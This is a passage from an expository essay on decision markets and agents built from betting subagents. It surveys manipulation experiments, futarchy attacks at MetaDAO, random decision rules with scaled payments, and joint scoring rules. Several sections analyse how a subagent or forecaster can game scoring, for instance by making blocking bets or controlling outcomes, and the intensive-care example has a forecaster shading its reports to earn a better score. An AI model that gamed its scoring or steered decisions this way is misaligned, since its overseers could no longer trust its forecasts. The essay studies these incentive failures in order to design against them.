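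Critch and Russell's agent cannot be steered this way, because the principals settle the whole policy in advance and have no further say. The principals also value outcomes such as cake, and value weight only as a means to those outcomes. But the policy they agree on can still spend resources on settling bets. Alice and Bob each expected to be 7 better off betting on the cake's colour than splitting it, so each would give up almost that much to let the robot check the colour. They would accept that loss knowingly, whereas A makes others bear the loss from its trips to the card table.

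The theorem does not cover principals who keep some control over the system, and Critch leaves open whether principals would report their beliefs and wishes honestly when the policy depends on those reports. The subagents of a composite agent normally keep such control. They choose actions, place bets and gain influence from the results in every round, so the theorem cannot guarantee that their weights will keep tracking how well they predict.

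The Do rule does nothing about blocking bets either, because it updates the weights only on the agent's observations and gives the agent no reason to try the blocked option. Even when the agent does explore, the rule can be slow to correct an error. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) describes a case in which an agent that plans its experiments finds the best behaviour in k steps, while one that updates only on observations and samples each action according to the weights needs exponentially longer.

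## The view that other traders will punish a manipulator

A blocking bet fails if someone with enough money bets the other way. Robin Hanson argues that someone usually will, because a wrong price is a chance to make money. On this view, a decision market needs no special rule against manipulators as long as other traders are free to profit from them.

### How a distorted price pays those who correct it

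Suppose there is a 60% chance of rain, a share pays a dollar if it rains, and a manipulator wants to hold the price at 80 cents. Anyone who sells at 80 cents expects to gain 20 cents a share. The manipulator must either buy everything these sellers offer or let the price fall. If they offer 10,000 shares, the manipulator can expect to lose 2,000 dollars to them by holding the price.

*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator with a private target for the price, whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the price's distance from that target. The other traders don't know the target, but they allow for the bias they expect, so the average target has no effect on the price. The bias they can't foresee makes the price wrong more often, which makes knowing the truth more profitable. More traders then find it worthwhile to become informed,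 and prices can be more accurate on average than they would be without the manipulator.

The same thing happens to weights. Suppose A, with a weight of 0.55, bets as if rain had an 80% chance, while B, with a weight of 0.45, bets using the true chance of 60%. The price is 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.71. Each wet day multiplies A's odds against B by 0.8/0.6, and each dry day multiplies them by 0.2/0.4. If it rains on 12 days out of 20, A's weight falls to 0.13 and the price falls to about 0.63.

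Other traders can deter a manipulator only if they have enough money. If they sell n shares to a manipulator who holds the price d above the true value, the manipulator loses n × d, which it will accept if the decision is worth more to it. The market must also admit informed people. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, would admit even those who know what the decision-makers know, though his reason concerns the separate dispute over whether conditional prices show causal effects. Finally, the bets must be settled by facts that the manipulator does not control, as they are in most experiments on manipulation.

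### Experiments on price manipulation

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested the argument in a laboratory market in 2006. The asset paid one of three amounts. Half of the traders knew one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the rest knew the second, so together they had enough information to work out the payout. Some traders also received a bonus that rose with the median price, which gave them a reason to push the price up. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports that the other traders knew the direction of this bias and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

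A second experiment by Oprea, Porter, Hanson and others added observers, who watched the market and guessed whether the asset was worth 0 or 100. The manipulators earned more if observers guessed a particular value, but they did not make the observers less accurate. In both experiments the manipulators bore their own trading losses while several of them shared the benefit of a distorted price, so each had a reason to leave the expensive trading to the others.

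Deck and colleagues removed these restraints. Eight traders each received 300 units of experimental money and a private signal about which of two events would occur. The signal was correct two times out of three. One manipulator received 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market, and knew for certain which event would occur. Forecasters watched the trading and divided 100 units between the two events. The manipulator's pay depended only on how many units the forecasters put on the wrong event.

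In a session without manipulators, the average price had a correlation of 0.69 with the best estimate possible from all eight signals. In another session with extra cash but no manipulators, the correlation was 0.59. When a manipulator was active in 16 of the 20 periods, it was 0.02. Forecasters with no earlier experience did worse than chance, with a correlation of −0.51 between their investments and the truth.

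The manipulators made money in almost 70% of the periods in which they traded, even though they had no reason to care whether they did. Hanson's argument implies that they should have lost money to the other traders. The ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their endowments in those periods, or about 216 units between them. Because one trader's loss is another's gain, the manipulator's average return was 18%.

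These manipulators most likely profited because they knew the outcome, so the person distorting the market was also the best-informed trader in it. That may not be the only reason. Deck and colleagues cite an experiment by Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz in which an uninformed robot also made a profit by buying early and selling late.

Deck and colleagues designed the experiment to favour the manipulator, and they ran only one session under each condition, with the same eight traders throughout. The result shows that a rich manipulator can defeat a market, but not how rich it has to be. Some information also survived in the bids and asks that nobody had yet accepted, which a decision rule that uses only prices would miss. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of bids and asks, and the most successful forecasters watched the balance between unfilled bids and asks.

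Field evidence long favoured Hanson. When the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and later cancelled them, their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied a century of attempts to manipulate political betting markets and found that prices usually moved at first and then quickly returned close to their earlier levels. But it is hard to know from historical cases how prices would have moved without interference.

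Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a randomised experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money that they could turn into charitable donations. In each market they randomly chose to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5, or place no bet. This opened a gap of about 10 points between the raised and lowered markets, which narrowed to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

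Busier markets recovered faster. The table gives the gap that remained after a week, with the markets divided at the median of each feature, except for the question of whether they also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus:

| Feature of the market | Gap where the feature was high or present | Gap where it was low or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 |
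| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Total trading volume | 6.9 | 8.1 |

Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level, but the pattern fits Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation that people learn from prices. A trader who sees that a price has risen from 50% to 55% may assume that somebody has information, and an outside forecast makes that mistake less likely.

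Nobody could earn much by undoing the price moves in this experiment, because Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market in which the move would have cost more than 200 units of play money, worth 2 dollars to a charity. They then repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, where they spent an average of only 15.72 dollars on each bet to move prices by 4 points. The price gap narrowed but persisted on all six days for which they had complete data. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect, but did not test, that a shift of the same size would last longer in a very large market, because undoing it would cost more and a big bet looks better informed.

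A lasting shift of about 3 points in each direction would matter little to someone who wanted a rough forecast, but it could decide an agent's choice between two nearly equal options if the agent took whichever had the higher price.

Even an accurate price is useless if people ignore it. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) found that managers used prices too little when the market had manipulators, and that mere suspicion of manipulation led to worse policies. An agent that automatically follows prices avoids this problem, but it also cannot distrust a price that looks wrong.

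### Attempts to buy a decision

MetaDAO, an organisation that runs on the Solana blockchain, makes decisions by futarchy. For each proposal it opens two markets in its own token, META, one conditional on the proposal passing and the other on it failing. For the proposal to pass, the price in the first market usually has to exceed the price in the second by a set margin, such as the 3% in an example from Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*. CoinDesk (2025) reported that MetaDAO hired Hanson as an adviser this way, after traders valued META more highly with him than without him. His fee was 20.9 META over two years, then worth about 24,000 dollars.

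A trader named Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 worth of META from MetaDAO at less than the market price. According to Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, he put $250,000 into manipulating the markets, much of it into bidding up the pass price, and the proposal still failed. Hawkins seems to have been testing whether futarchy was merely voting by the rich, based on the MetaDAO founder's account in Solana Compass' *What is Futarchy?*

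This supports Hanson's view, but not very strongly. The account comes from the founder of the organisation that resisted the attempt, and Hawkins stood to gain only a discount on 50,000 dollars' worth of tokens. It also doesn't show that he lost 250,000 dollars, because the market should have refunded his bets on the proposal passing when it failed.

Refunds change who gets punished. For bets on what will happen if a proposal passes, there are four cases:

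| What the manipulator wants | If the manipulation works | If other traders defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| To push a bad proposal through | The proposal passes, and the manipulator loses money to its opponents | The proposal fails, and everyone gets a refund |
| To block a good proposal | The proposal fails, and everyone gets a refund | The proposal passes, and the manipulator loses money to its opponents |

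Traders who defeat a bad proposal therefore earn nothing from betting against it, although they would have made money if it had passed. They still have some incentive to bet against it, because nobody knows in advance whether it will pass, but that incentive shrinks as defeat becomes more likely.

The forum post *futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several hypothetical attacks on organisations like MetaDAO. In one, a proposer asks for a million dollars for consulting work that the organisation doesn't need. A token would be worth 0.98 dollars if the proposal passed and 1.00 if it failed, and the rules require the pass price to be 2% above the fail price. The proposer must therefore hold the pass price at 1.02 by buying tokens from other traders at 4 cents more than they are worth. Buying 10 million tokens this way costs the proposer 400,000 dollars. The sellers profit,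 as Hanson predicted, but the proposal passes and the proposer is still 600,000 dollars ahead.

This attack would be unprofitable only if traders sold more than 25 million tokens. Ordinary holders may not sell that many, because if they sell on condition that the proposal passes and it does, they give up their stake in the organisation. Someone who thinks the proposal is slightly harmful may still prefer to keep their tokens. Letting people without tokens bet against the proposal would bring in more money, but those people would have to accept the risk of being wrong.

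A proposer can increase that risk by leaving out details. In another example, a sceptic thinks a vague proposal has a 60% chance of being bad, in which case betting against it would earn $26,000, and a 40% chance of being good, in which case the same bet would lose $60,000. The bet's expected value is 0.6 × $26,000 − 0.4 × $60,000 = −$8,400, so the sceptic doesn't bet, despite thinking the proposal is probably bad.

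Hanson advised MetaDAO to attract more trading. *Meeting with Robin Hanson* suggests paying market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell, perhaps 10% of the value a proposal adds, and paying the proposer 5%. If there are a million tokens and the price is 10 dollars with the proposal and 8 without it, the market makers would share 200,000 dollars and the proposer would get 100,000. More trading should make prices more expensive to distort. But a proposer whose reward depends on the difference between the two prices would have a further reason to widen it.

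The gatekeeper post concludes that somebody has to review proposals before trading starts, but concedes that the reviewers could let through bad proposals of their own.

### When the manipulator controls the outcome

Another example in *futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* goes beyond price manipulation. A proposer asks for 300,000 dollars to arrange a partnership that would cost 180,000 dollars to deliver. Traders suspect that the proposer will take the money and do nothing, which would make each token worth 0.99 dollars if the proposal passes. The proposer holds the pass price at 1.02 dollars and, if the traders are right, loses 3 cents on each token bought at that price.

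If traders sell 4 million tokens, the proposer loses 120,000 dollars, which is less than the work would cost, so the proposer accepts the loss and does nothing. If they sell 10 million, the loss would be 300,000 dollars, so the proposer does the work. The tokens are then worth what the proposer paid for them, and the sellers make no profit. Their forecast that the proposer would do nothing was reasonable, but betting heavily on it gave the proposer a reason to do the work.

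In this case the pressure did some good, because the work got done. A subagent that steers need not do anything useful. Suppose that, in the rain example, A can make it rain and does so every day. A still bets as if the chance of rain were 80%, and B still bets on 60%, which would be the correct forecast if A left the weather alone. A's odds grow by a third each day, and after 20 days its weight is 0.997. When A could only move the price, the same bets against B reduced its weight to 0.13.

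More money betting against a manipulator makes the problem worse when the manipulator controls the outcome. The manipulator that bought 10,000 shares at 80 cents expected to lose 2,000 dollars when it couldn't control the weather. If it can guarantee rain, it gains 2,000 dollars. If honest traders push the price down to 60 cents by selling before it buys, it gains 4,000 dollars because it pays less for the same shares.

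Traders who know what A can do will stop selling, and the price will rise towards a dollar. If A can raise the chance of rain only to 70%, competition will drive the price to 70 cents. The market still corrects itself in the sense that the price becomes correct given what A will do. But it does not restore the chance that rain would have had without A, and nobody earns a profit for trying to restore it. If A secretly chooses each day whether to make it rain, the other traders cannot find the right price in time.

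Real markets have this problem too. Some bets pay according to the market price of another asset at a set time, so a bettor can try to win by trading that asset just before the bet settles. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies a market whose trades are recorded on a blockchain, which makes it possible to identify likely manipulators and measure their gains. The practice transferred wealth to them from people trading for reasons other than inside knowledge, and made the price of the underlying asset less informative. Most earlier research had concluded that manipulation need not make prices less accurate, but much of it concerned people who could move the price of a bet without affecting the result.

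Threats are another form of control. In the gatekeeper post, a firm asks for a $500,000 grant for services worth $100,000, and credibly threatens to withdraw its support if it doesn't get the money. Because of the threat, a token would be worth $0.965 instead of $1.00 if the proposal failed. The proposal then needs a pass price of only $0.984, and it passes at its fair price of $0.99. Better-informed traders can't prevent this, because both prices are already correct.

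### New subagents as outside traders

Bets inside a composite agent also lack the outside money that Hanson's argument relies on. Total wealth is fixed, so the other subagents can't outbid one that holds most of it. A designer could try to add outside money by creating new subagents and giving them currency to bet with.

This can break a blocking bet. In the earlier example, left pays 5 dollars and right pays 10, but A uses its weight of 0.55 to bet that right pays nothing, which holds the estimate for right at 4.50. Suppose a newcomer, C, arrives with new currency equal to 0.12 of the existing total and bets that right pays 10. The estimate rises to (0.45 + 0.12) × 10/1.12, or about 5.09 dollars, so the agent goes right. A loses everything, and C nearly doubles its money. Hanson's argument holds here because A could move the price but could not change what right paid.

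But C succeeded because the designer issued new money, which cut A's share to 0.49 before anyone bet. If B had paid for C's stake, the estimate would have stayed at 4.50. If any subagent can create newcomers with new money, A can create some that bet as it does. If only the designer can, the designer has to judge which newcomers deserve the money, much as the reviewers in the gatekeeper post have to judge proposals.

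Newcomers do less well when the bets are about the agent's own actions. Suppose A, B and a newcomer, C, start with weights of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. A and C both give "left" a probability of 0.9, while B gives it 0.3. A keeps sending the agent left, so B loses weight to both A and C. Because A and C make the same prediction, the ratio between their weights stays at 11 to 1, and A ends up with about 0.92 of the weight and remains in charge.

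C could try to beat A by giving "left" a probability of 1. While A keeps going left, C would gain a ninth on A every round and overtake it in the 23rd. But A can go right in any round before that, and C would then lose everything because it gave "right" no chance.

Creating more subagents doesn't help against the stacked deck. The designer could replace B with 32 newcomers that share its weight of 0.45 equally, each betting everything on a different sequence of five colours. One of them will match A's record by naming all five cards correctly. But it will have started with only a thirty-second of B's weight, so A's odds against it will be 352 to 9, the same as they would have been against B. If the designer keeps replacing the losers with newly funded subagents that can't see the card either, A will keep winning their money.

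## The view that some choices must be left to chance

Other traders can profit from betting against a false price only if the market eventually settles those bets, and a decision market never settles bets on options the agent doesn't choose. Some researchers conclude that the agent must sometimes choose at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested.

### Why the best forecast cannot simply win

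In 2010, Othman and Sandholm studied an agent that asks a single expert what would follow from each action and takes the action with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues credit them with the first formal account of the incentives this creates. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats good and bad outcomes alike keeps the expert honest. Such a rule gives the same score to a correct 70% forecast of success as to a correct 70% forecast of failure.

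In their example, one action leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. The expert knows both probabilities and earns a logarithmic score. If it reports honestly, the agent takes the first action, and the expert expects a score of ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If it says the first action has only a 0.2 chance of success, the agent takes the second, and the expert expects a higher score of 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75, or about −0.56. Nobody can catch the lie, because the expert told the truth about the only action the agent took.

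Under any strictly proper scoring rule that treats the two outcomes alike, an honest expert expects its worst score on events it considers a toss-up, and a better score the closer an event is to certain in either direction. The expert therefore prefers that the agent take an action that will probably fail over one with an even chance of success.

An asymmetric scoring rule can fix this for a single expert. Suppose the expert gives the chosen action a probability p of success, and it earns 2p − p² if the action succeeds and loses p² if it fails. Its expected score from honest reporting is then p², which rises with the chance of success. If the expert gives the better action a 0.5 chance of success and the worse one 0.25, it expects to score 0.25 from the better action and 0.0625 from the worse one, so it prefers the better action, as the agent does.

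The repair fails when there are several forecasters, because a market pays each of them only for improving on the previous forecast. Chen and colleagues return to the manager who is hiring a developer. The market gives the first developer a 60% chance of finishing on time and the second 80%. One trader thinks the correct figures are 70% and 80%. If the manager hires the second developer, the trader earns nothing because she has not improved that forecast. If the manager hires the first, the trader expects to earn 0.49 − 0.48 = 0.01 under the lopsided rule. To collect on what she knows about the first developer, she can make a blocking bet that pushes the second one's forecast below 70%. The manager then hires the first developer, and the market cancels the false forecast.

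### Random choice with scaled payments

Chen and colleagues propose a remedy in which the agent draws its action from a decision rule with full support, meaning every action has some chance of being taken. The agent then divides each forecaster's score by the probability the rule gave to the action it drew. A score for an action with a 50% chance is doubled, and a score for an action with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100.

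Let d(a) be the probability of drawing action a, q(o|a) the probability that a forecaster gives to outcome o after that action, and s(o, a) the forecaster's ordinary score if o follows. Then

expected payment = sum over a of d(a) × [sum over o of q(o|a) × s(o, a)/d(a)] = sum over a and o of q(o|a) × s(o, a)

The probabilities of the actions cancel in the expected payment, so a forecaster expects the same payment as if the agent could take every action and settle a separate prediction market on each. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by changing the agent's choice, and because s is a proper scoring rule, it maximises its expected payment by reporting honestly.

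Suppose the agent in Othman and Sandholm's example takes the action with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. The lie that used to pay now costs the expert about 0.22:

| Report on the better action | Expected score if the best forecast always wins | Expected score with random choice and scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | −0.69 | −1.26 |
| 0.2 (false) | −0.56 | −1.48 |

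Chen and colleagues also prove that full support is necessary for honesty to be strictly best. If two forecasters disagree only about an action that the agent will never take, any given report earns both of them the same expected payment. At least one of them therefore loses nothing by giving the other's report, so honesty cannot be strictly best for both.

This answers the blocking bet. Under the scaled rule, A's expected loss from betting that right pays nothing is the same as if the agent were sure to go right. Even without scaling, an agent that goes right in one round out of a hundred will ruin A after about a hundred rounds on average.

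The guarantee covers only each forecast taken by itself, so a trader who bets several times may still mislead the others first and profit by correcting them later. It also assumes that forecasters don't care which action the agent takes. In the example, the false report moves the probability of the worse action from 1% to 99%, so an expert who prefers that action by more than about 0.23 in units of score will still lie. The decision-maker can deter this by scaling up all the scores, but has to pay for the increase.

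### What randomness costs

An agent that follows this rule sometimes takes bad actions on purpose, but for a choice like this one, the randomness costs little compared with the loss it guards against. If right pays 10 dollars and left pays 5, a 1% chance of going left costs an average of 5 cents a round, while A's blocking bet cost the agent 5 dollars every round.

But the rule must give every action some chance of being chosen, including disastrous ones. If an action would destroy the agent and has a 1% chance of being chosen each round, the agent has a 63% chance of destroying itself within 100 rounds. A designer could remove such actions from the list, but would then have to decide which actions to remove without relying on the market.

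The agent must also keep its promise to choose at random. Chen and colleagues concede that managers prefer to hire faster developers, and that a manager's promise to risk hiring a slower one is "simply not credible". If traders expect the manager to ignore an unwelcome draw, they will bet as if the option with the best forecast is always chosen. A machine can perhaps commit itself more convincingly than a manager can, provided no subagent can interfere with the draw.

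The scaled payments also limit how strongly a decision-maker can favor the best action. Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker with a limited budget must give every action a minimum probability, equal to the largest unscaled payment it might owe for that action divided by the budget. If that payment is 1 for each action and the budget is 20, every action needs at least a 5% chance. With two actions, the better one can still have a 95% chance, but with twenty, all of them must be equally likely and the forecasts no longer influence the choice.

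Someone has to cover these payments, and *Securities Based Decision Markets* shows that the design can shift the liability but can't remove it. If traders pay in advance, they can't lose more than they paid. A trader might pay 50 cents for a share that pays 100 dollars if the agent takes an action it has a 1% chance of taking and the action succeeds. The trader gets no refund if the agent does something else. The organiser must find 100 dollars for every winning share, and no deposit fixed beforehand is certain to be enough. If the organiser pays in advance instead, the traders carry the liability. Outside insurers could also take it on for either side.

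A composite agent with a fixed total of internal currency has no outside insurers to cover a subagent's losses. If a loss can grow a hundredfold, a subagent can therefore safely stake no more than 1% of its wealth. But it then stakes only about 1% on ordinary actions too, where the scaling hardly matters, so weight moves very slowly towards the subagents that predict well.

A further difficulty is that the proof assumes forecasters care only about their average payment, whereas Kelly bettors maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. For a Kelly bettor with a wealth of 1, a sure gain of 0.1 raises that logarithm by 0.095. A 1% chance of gaining 10 has the same average value but raises the logarithm by only 0.01 × ln 11, or about 0.024, in expectation. A Kelly bettor would still prefer that the agent take the actions the bettor knows most about.

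A designer could avoid both problems by scaling the change in the log odds between subagents instead of the payments. No subagent would then go into debt, and one that cares about its log odds would gain nothing in expectation from changing the draw. But suppose B gives success an 80% chance after a particular action and A gives it 50%. A success would ordinarily multiply B's odds relative to A by 1.6. If the action had only a 1% chance of being drawn, the scaled rule would multiply them by 1.6¹⁰⁰, or more than 10²⁰. B would then have practically all the weight after one success, even though A had considered success as likely as failure.

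This version also shows the limits of randomness as protection against private predictability. Under the scaled rule, A expects to gain ln 2 a round from the card table however rarely the agent goes left, so A has no reason to steer the agent left. This seems fair if A only saw the card, because A now earns the same amount from its knowledge whoever chooses the action. But A still profits if it stacked the deck, which the derivation doesn't cover because it assumes that forecasters can affect which action the agent takes but not what follows from it.

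Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, argue against random decisions because they can mean deliberately choosing badly and can lead to large worst-case losses. They propose paying forecasters for predicting a substitute signal instead. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) also keeps the choice deterministic, by scoring forecasters against one another.

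### Putting money behind policies

A commenter on Demski's proposal for limiting the returns from rare events suggested another way to use chance, which borrows from EXP3. EXP3 is a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options when only the chosen option's result is known. It keeps a weight for each option, picks one at random according to the weights, and adjusts that option's weight based on the result.

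In the commenter's version, investors put money on policies instead of forecasting their effects. The agent picks each policy with a probability proportional to the money on it. It then takes money from the investors who backed the chosen policy and gives it to those who backed the others. The amount depends on how far the result fell short of the best possible outcome.

Suppose A puts its weight of 0.55 behind going left and B puts its 0.45 behind going right. Going left earns 5 dollars, going right earns 8, and the best possible result is 10. The commenter gave no formula for the charge, but EXP3 with small steps suggests one. The charge to the backers of the chosen policy is a fixed rate, say 0.2, times the fraction by which the result fell short of the best possible, times the weight behind the other policies.

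If the agent goes left, A pays B 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.045. If it goes right, B pays A 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.022. The agent goes left with probability 0.55 and right with probability 0.45, so B expects to gain about 0.015 a round. Weight therefore drifts towards the better policy. But B loses money whenever the agent goes right, even if B knows exactly what going right will pay. The commenter acknowledged this risk.

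A can't make a blocking bet here, because it can't bet that going right would be a disaster. It can only bet on a different policy, and it loses whenever the agent tries that policy and the result falls short. The agent also never asks A for a forecast, so it doesn't need to divide anything by a tiny probability to give A a reason to report honestly.

But the agent also loses the forecasts. If B discovers that right has become dangerous, it can move its money but can't tell the agent why, or how dangerous it is. The commenter therefore suggested running ordinary decision markets alongside, using their forecasts only to reduce the effect of luck on the charges. He suspected one could prove such a combination optimal but offered no proof.

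The scheme also works only if the subagents can't affect the results. If A can spoil whatever the agent finds on the right, each visit there will transfer weight from B to A, and the agent will learn to go left.

### What a conditional price measures

The case for random decisions gained a wider audience in 2025 through a dispute about futarchy. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that even when nobody manipulates conditional markets, their prices estimate what to expect on learning that a government has adopted a policy, but the government needs to know what adopting the policy would cause. That effect is the quantity written with Do in the theorem on Pareto-optimal policies.

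For example, suppose a company's chief executive is slightly worse than his likely replacement, so firing him would raise the share price a little. Traders have also heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates him and would harm the company to hurt him. If the chair fires him, the rumour is probably true. Traders will therefore offer less for the shares on condition that he is fired, even though firing him would itself help the company.

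Dynomight argues that even when prices alone make the decision, so that it can't reveal anybody's private motives, it can still reveal what other traders know. For example, say a bent coin has either a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads, and you think these equally likely. A contract that pays a dollar on heads is then worth 40 cents to you. But if a laser scan will measure the coin, and the seller will refund your money if heads turns out to be less likely than tails, the contract is worth 60 cents, because the bet stands only if the coin is the 60% one. A market full of well-informed traders provides the same kind of information as the scan, but less reliably.

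This can reverse the order of two options. Dynomight describes a plain coin that lands heads 60% of the time and a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The coin with the higher price will be flipped, and bets on the other will be cancelled. If other traders might discover which way the trick coin lands, its contract is the better purchase. If it always lands heads, they will bid the price up and the contract will pay. If it always lands tails, they will bid the price down and the buyer will get a refund.

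Dynomight also offers a proof that no change to the payouts would make people bid what they believe, as long as the market cancels bets when the price ends below some threshold. As in the argument that full support is necessary, beliefs about what would have happened in the cancelled cases can't affect anyone's payment, so no payment can make people reveal them.

One commenter replied that the distortion affects only options that look unlikely to win. Overpaying for the trick coin is safe while the market will probably cancel the bet, but a buyer whose bid puts that coin in the lead may have to play it. On this view, the best option can still have the highest price even when the losing options are mispriced.

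### The coin test on Manifold

Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, created a real market on the two coins. Everyone knew the odds of both coins and that the nature of the trick coin would be revealed 24 hours before the market closed. After the close, the coin with the higher price would be flipped and the bets on the other would be cancelled.

Traders soon pushed the trick coin's market to about 90%, although everyone knew its chance of heads was 59%, less than the plain coin's 60%. Another user opened derivative markets on the two coins to try to close the gap, but the gap remained.

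That price was reasonable given the rules. Suppose traders expected the market to pick the wrong coin a tenth of the time, even after the revelation. The probability that the trick coin always landed heads and the market flipped it would then be 0.59 × 0.9 = 0.531, and the probability that it always landed tails and the market flipped it would be 0.41 × 0.1 = 0.041. A contract on the trick coin would be worth 0.531/(0.531 + 0.041), or about 93 cents.

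The test confirmed that prices can be far from the causal estimate, but it didn't show that the market would choose badly. As Dynomight acknowledged, the prices were right by the time the market closed. An agent that waits for the revelation and then picks the better coin gets heads with probability 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6 = 0.836, compared with 0.6 if it chooses the plain coin at once. Some users also thought the case was contrived because real policies rarely come with exact odds and a scheduled revelation.

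Dynomight therefore proposed a second case in which the error lasts until the decision. Each day, the market draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 it decides immediately, on a 2 it reveals the trick coin's nature, and otherwise it waits, so the decision comes before the revelation half the time. If the trick coin's contract has the higher price before the revelation, and the market picks the right coin afterwards, that contract is worth 0.59/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or about 74 cents. The market will then flip the trick coin whenever the decision comes before the revelation.

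This mistake lowers the agent's chance of success by only one percentage point, from 60% to 59%. But under the same rules, the trick coin would stay ahead even if its chance of heads were only 45%, because its contract would still be worth 62 cents. The mistake would then lower the agent's chance of success by 15 percentage points.

Hanson accepts that prices in both cases are badly biased and that basing decisions on them would be a mistake. He calls the problem decision selection bias and says it arises when traders set prices and new information then arrives before somebody decides. He says he has discussed it since 1999 and considers it avoidable, because those in charge can announce the time of a decision just before making it and can let people with inside information trade. For Dynomight's second case, he would hold a market just before each possible decision, with three options: the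 two coins and waiting. He adds that prices conditional on random decisions avoid the bias.

Hanson's remedies work well when the information comes from outside and somebody controls the timing. Adding the option to wait turns the coin problem into an advantage, because the market can price information that hasn't arrived yet. The remedies seem less reliable when the information is scattered among the traders.

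A later critic of futarchy gives the example of an enormous bronze bull proposed as a monument to prosperity. Suppose national welfare will be 110 if the economy is strong and 90 if it is weak, each equally likely, and the bull would reduce either figure by 1. If traders believe that the market will approve the bull only in a strong economy, they will expect welfare to be 109 if it is approved and 90 if it is rejected, so the market approves it, which helps make their belief true. By the same logic, the market could reject a useful rescue package because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming.

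The example works only if traders learn something from the approval that they couldn't already learn from the prices. If everyone could see by the close that the economy was strong, the prices would be 109 with the bull and 110 without it, and the market would reject the bull. The danger is therefore greatest when traders can't infer one another's information from the prices, which is also when a market would be most useful to a government.

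Ford's internal markets provide weak evidence of selection effects. In the mid-2000s, Ford let employees bet on how much interest possible car features would attract if the company tested them on customers. The economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that prices were far too optimistic for features that traded at low and intermediate prices. Traders may have reasoned that Ford would test an odd idea only if it had hidden merit. But Ford may also have cancelled the bets on features it never showed to customers, which would have given traders little reason to correct those prices.

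### Whether random decisions would repair futarchy

The critic who proposed the bronze bull example argues that randomness either fails to fix the problem or lets people buy policy. Suppose a government usually follows the market but decides 5% of proposals by tossing a coin. The bull passes with probability 0.975 in a strong economy and 0.025 in a weak one. Traders will expect welfare of 108.5 with the bull and 90.5 without it. The coin tosses reduce the bull's apparent benefit only from 19 to 18, although its true effect is a loss of 1.

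Chen and colleagues' rule would fix this case, because it also scales the bets. In a weak economy, the bull has only a 2.5% chance of passing, but bets on it would then count 40 times as much. The strong and weak economies would again count equally in the price, which would fall to 99 with the bull, against 100 without it. The same calculation lowers the trick coin's price from more than 90 cents to exactly 59. So the critic is right that a little randomness does little by itself, but the objection doesn't apply when the bets are also scaled.

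Another way to use chance is to settle only the bets on decisions made by coin toss and refund the rest. Because a random decision carries no information about the economy or the traders, the prices of these bets should reflect the decision's effects. But officials will want to use those prices to make the remaining decisions, which gives people a reason to distort the prices.

Suppose two firms compete for a contract worth $1 million. Officials award 1% of such contracts by coin toss, and in the rest they choose the firm with the higher betting price 80% of the time. The richer firm is the worse contractor, but it can bet on itself until its price is higher. It then wins through the officials' choice with probability 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, while its bets count only if a coin toss selects it, which happens 0.5% of the time. The manipulation stays profitable until the firm risks about $158 million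 (792,000/0.005). Anyone who bets against it must tie up money for the same 0.5% chance of being paid.

Multiplying every payout by 200 would make each bet matter as much as if it were certain to count. But each trader would have to pledge 200 times as much money to cover a bet of the same nominal size, so the richer firm could still pledge 158 million dollars before its expected losses exceeded its expected gains. The multiplication helps if an organiser with a large budget pays for accurate forecasts, as Chen and colleagues assume, but not if the traders must cover one another's winnings and one of them has most of the money, as the heaviest subagent in a composite agent may.

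## The view that each subagent needs a rival with the same knowledge

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto keeps forecasters honest by changing what the agent rewards, rather than by having it choose actions at random. Each forecaster competes against others with the same knowledge, so an action with an easily predicted result helps them all equally. The agent can then take the best action every time.

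Hudson's motivating example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% is therefore wrong because it brings the patient extra care, and a forecast of 20% is wrong because the patient then gets none. If the unit trains a forecaster by correcting it a little after each case, the forecasts will keep moving back and forth across 70%.

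A forecaster that could work out its best-scoring report would choose exactly 70%. This is the highest forecast that doesn't trigger extra care, so it is the closest to the 90% mortality that follows. Under the logarithmic rule, its expected score is −0.44, compared with −1.03 for a forecast just above 70%. Extra care would have saved seven of every nine patients who die.

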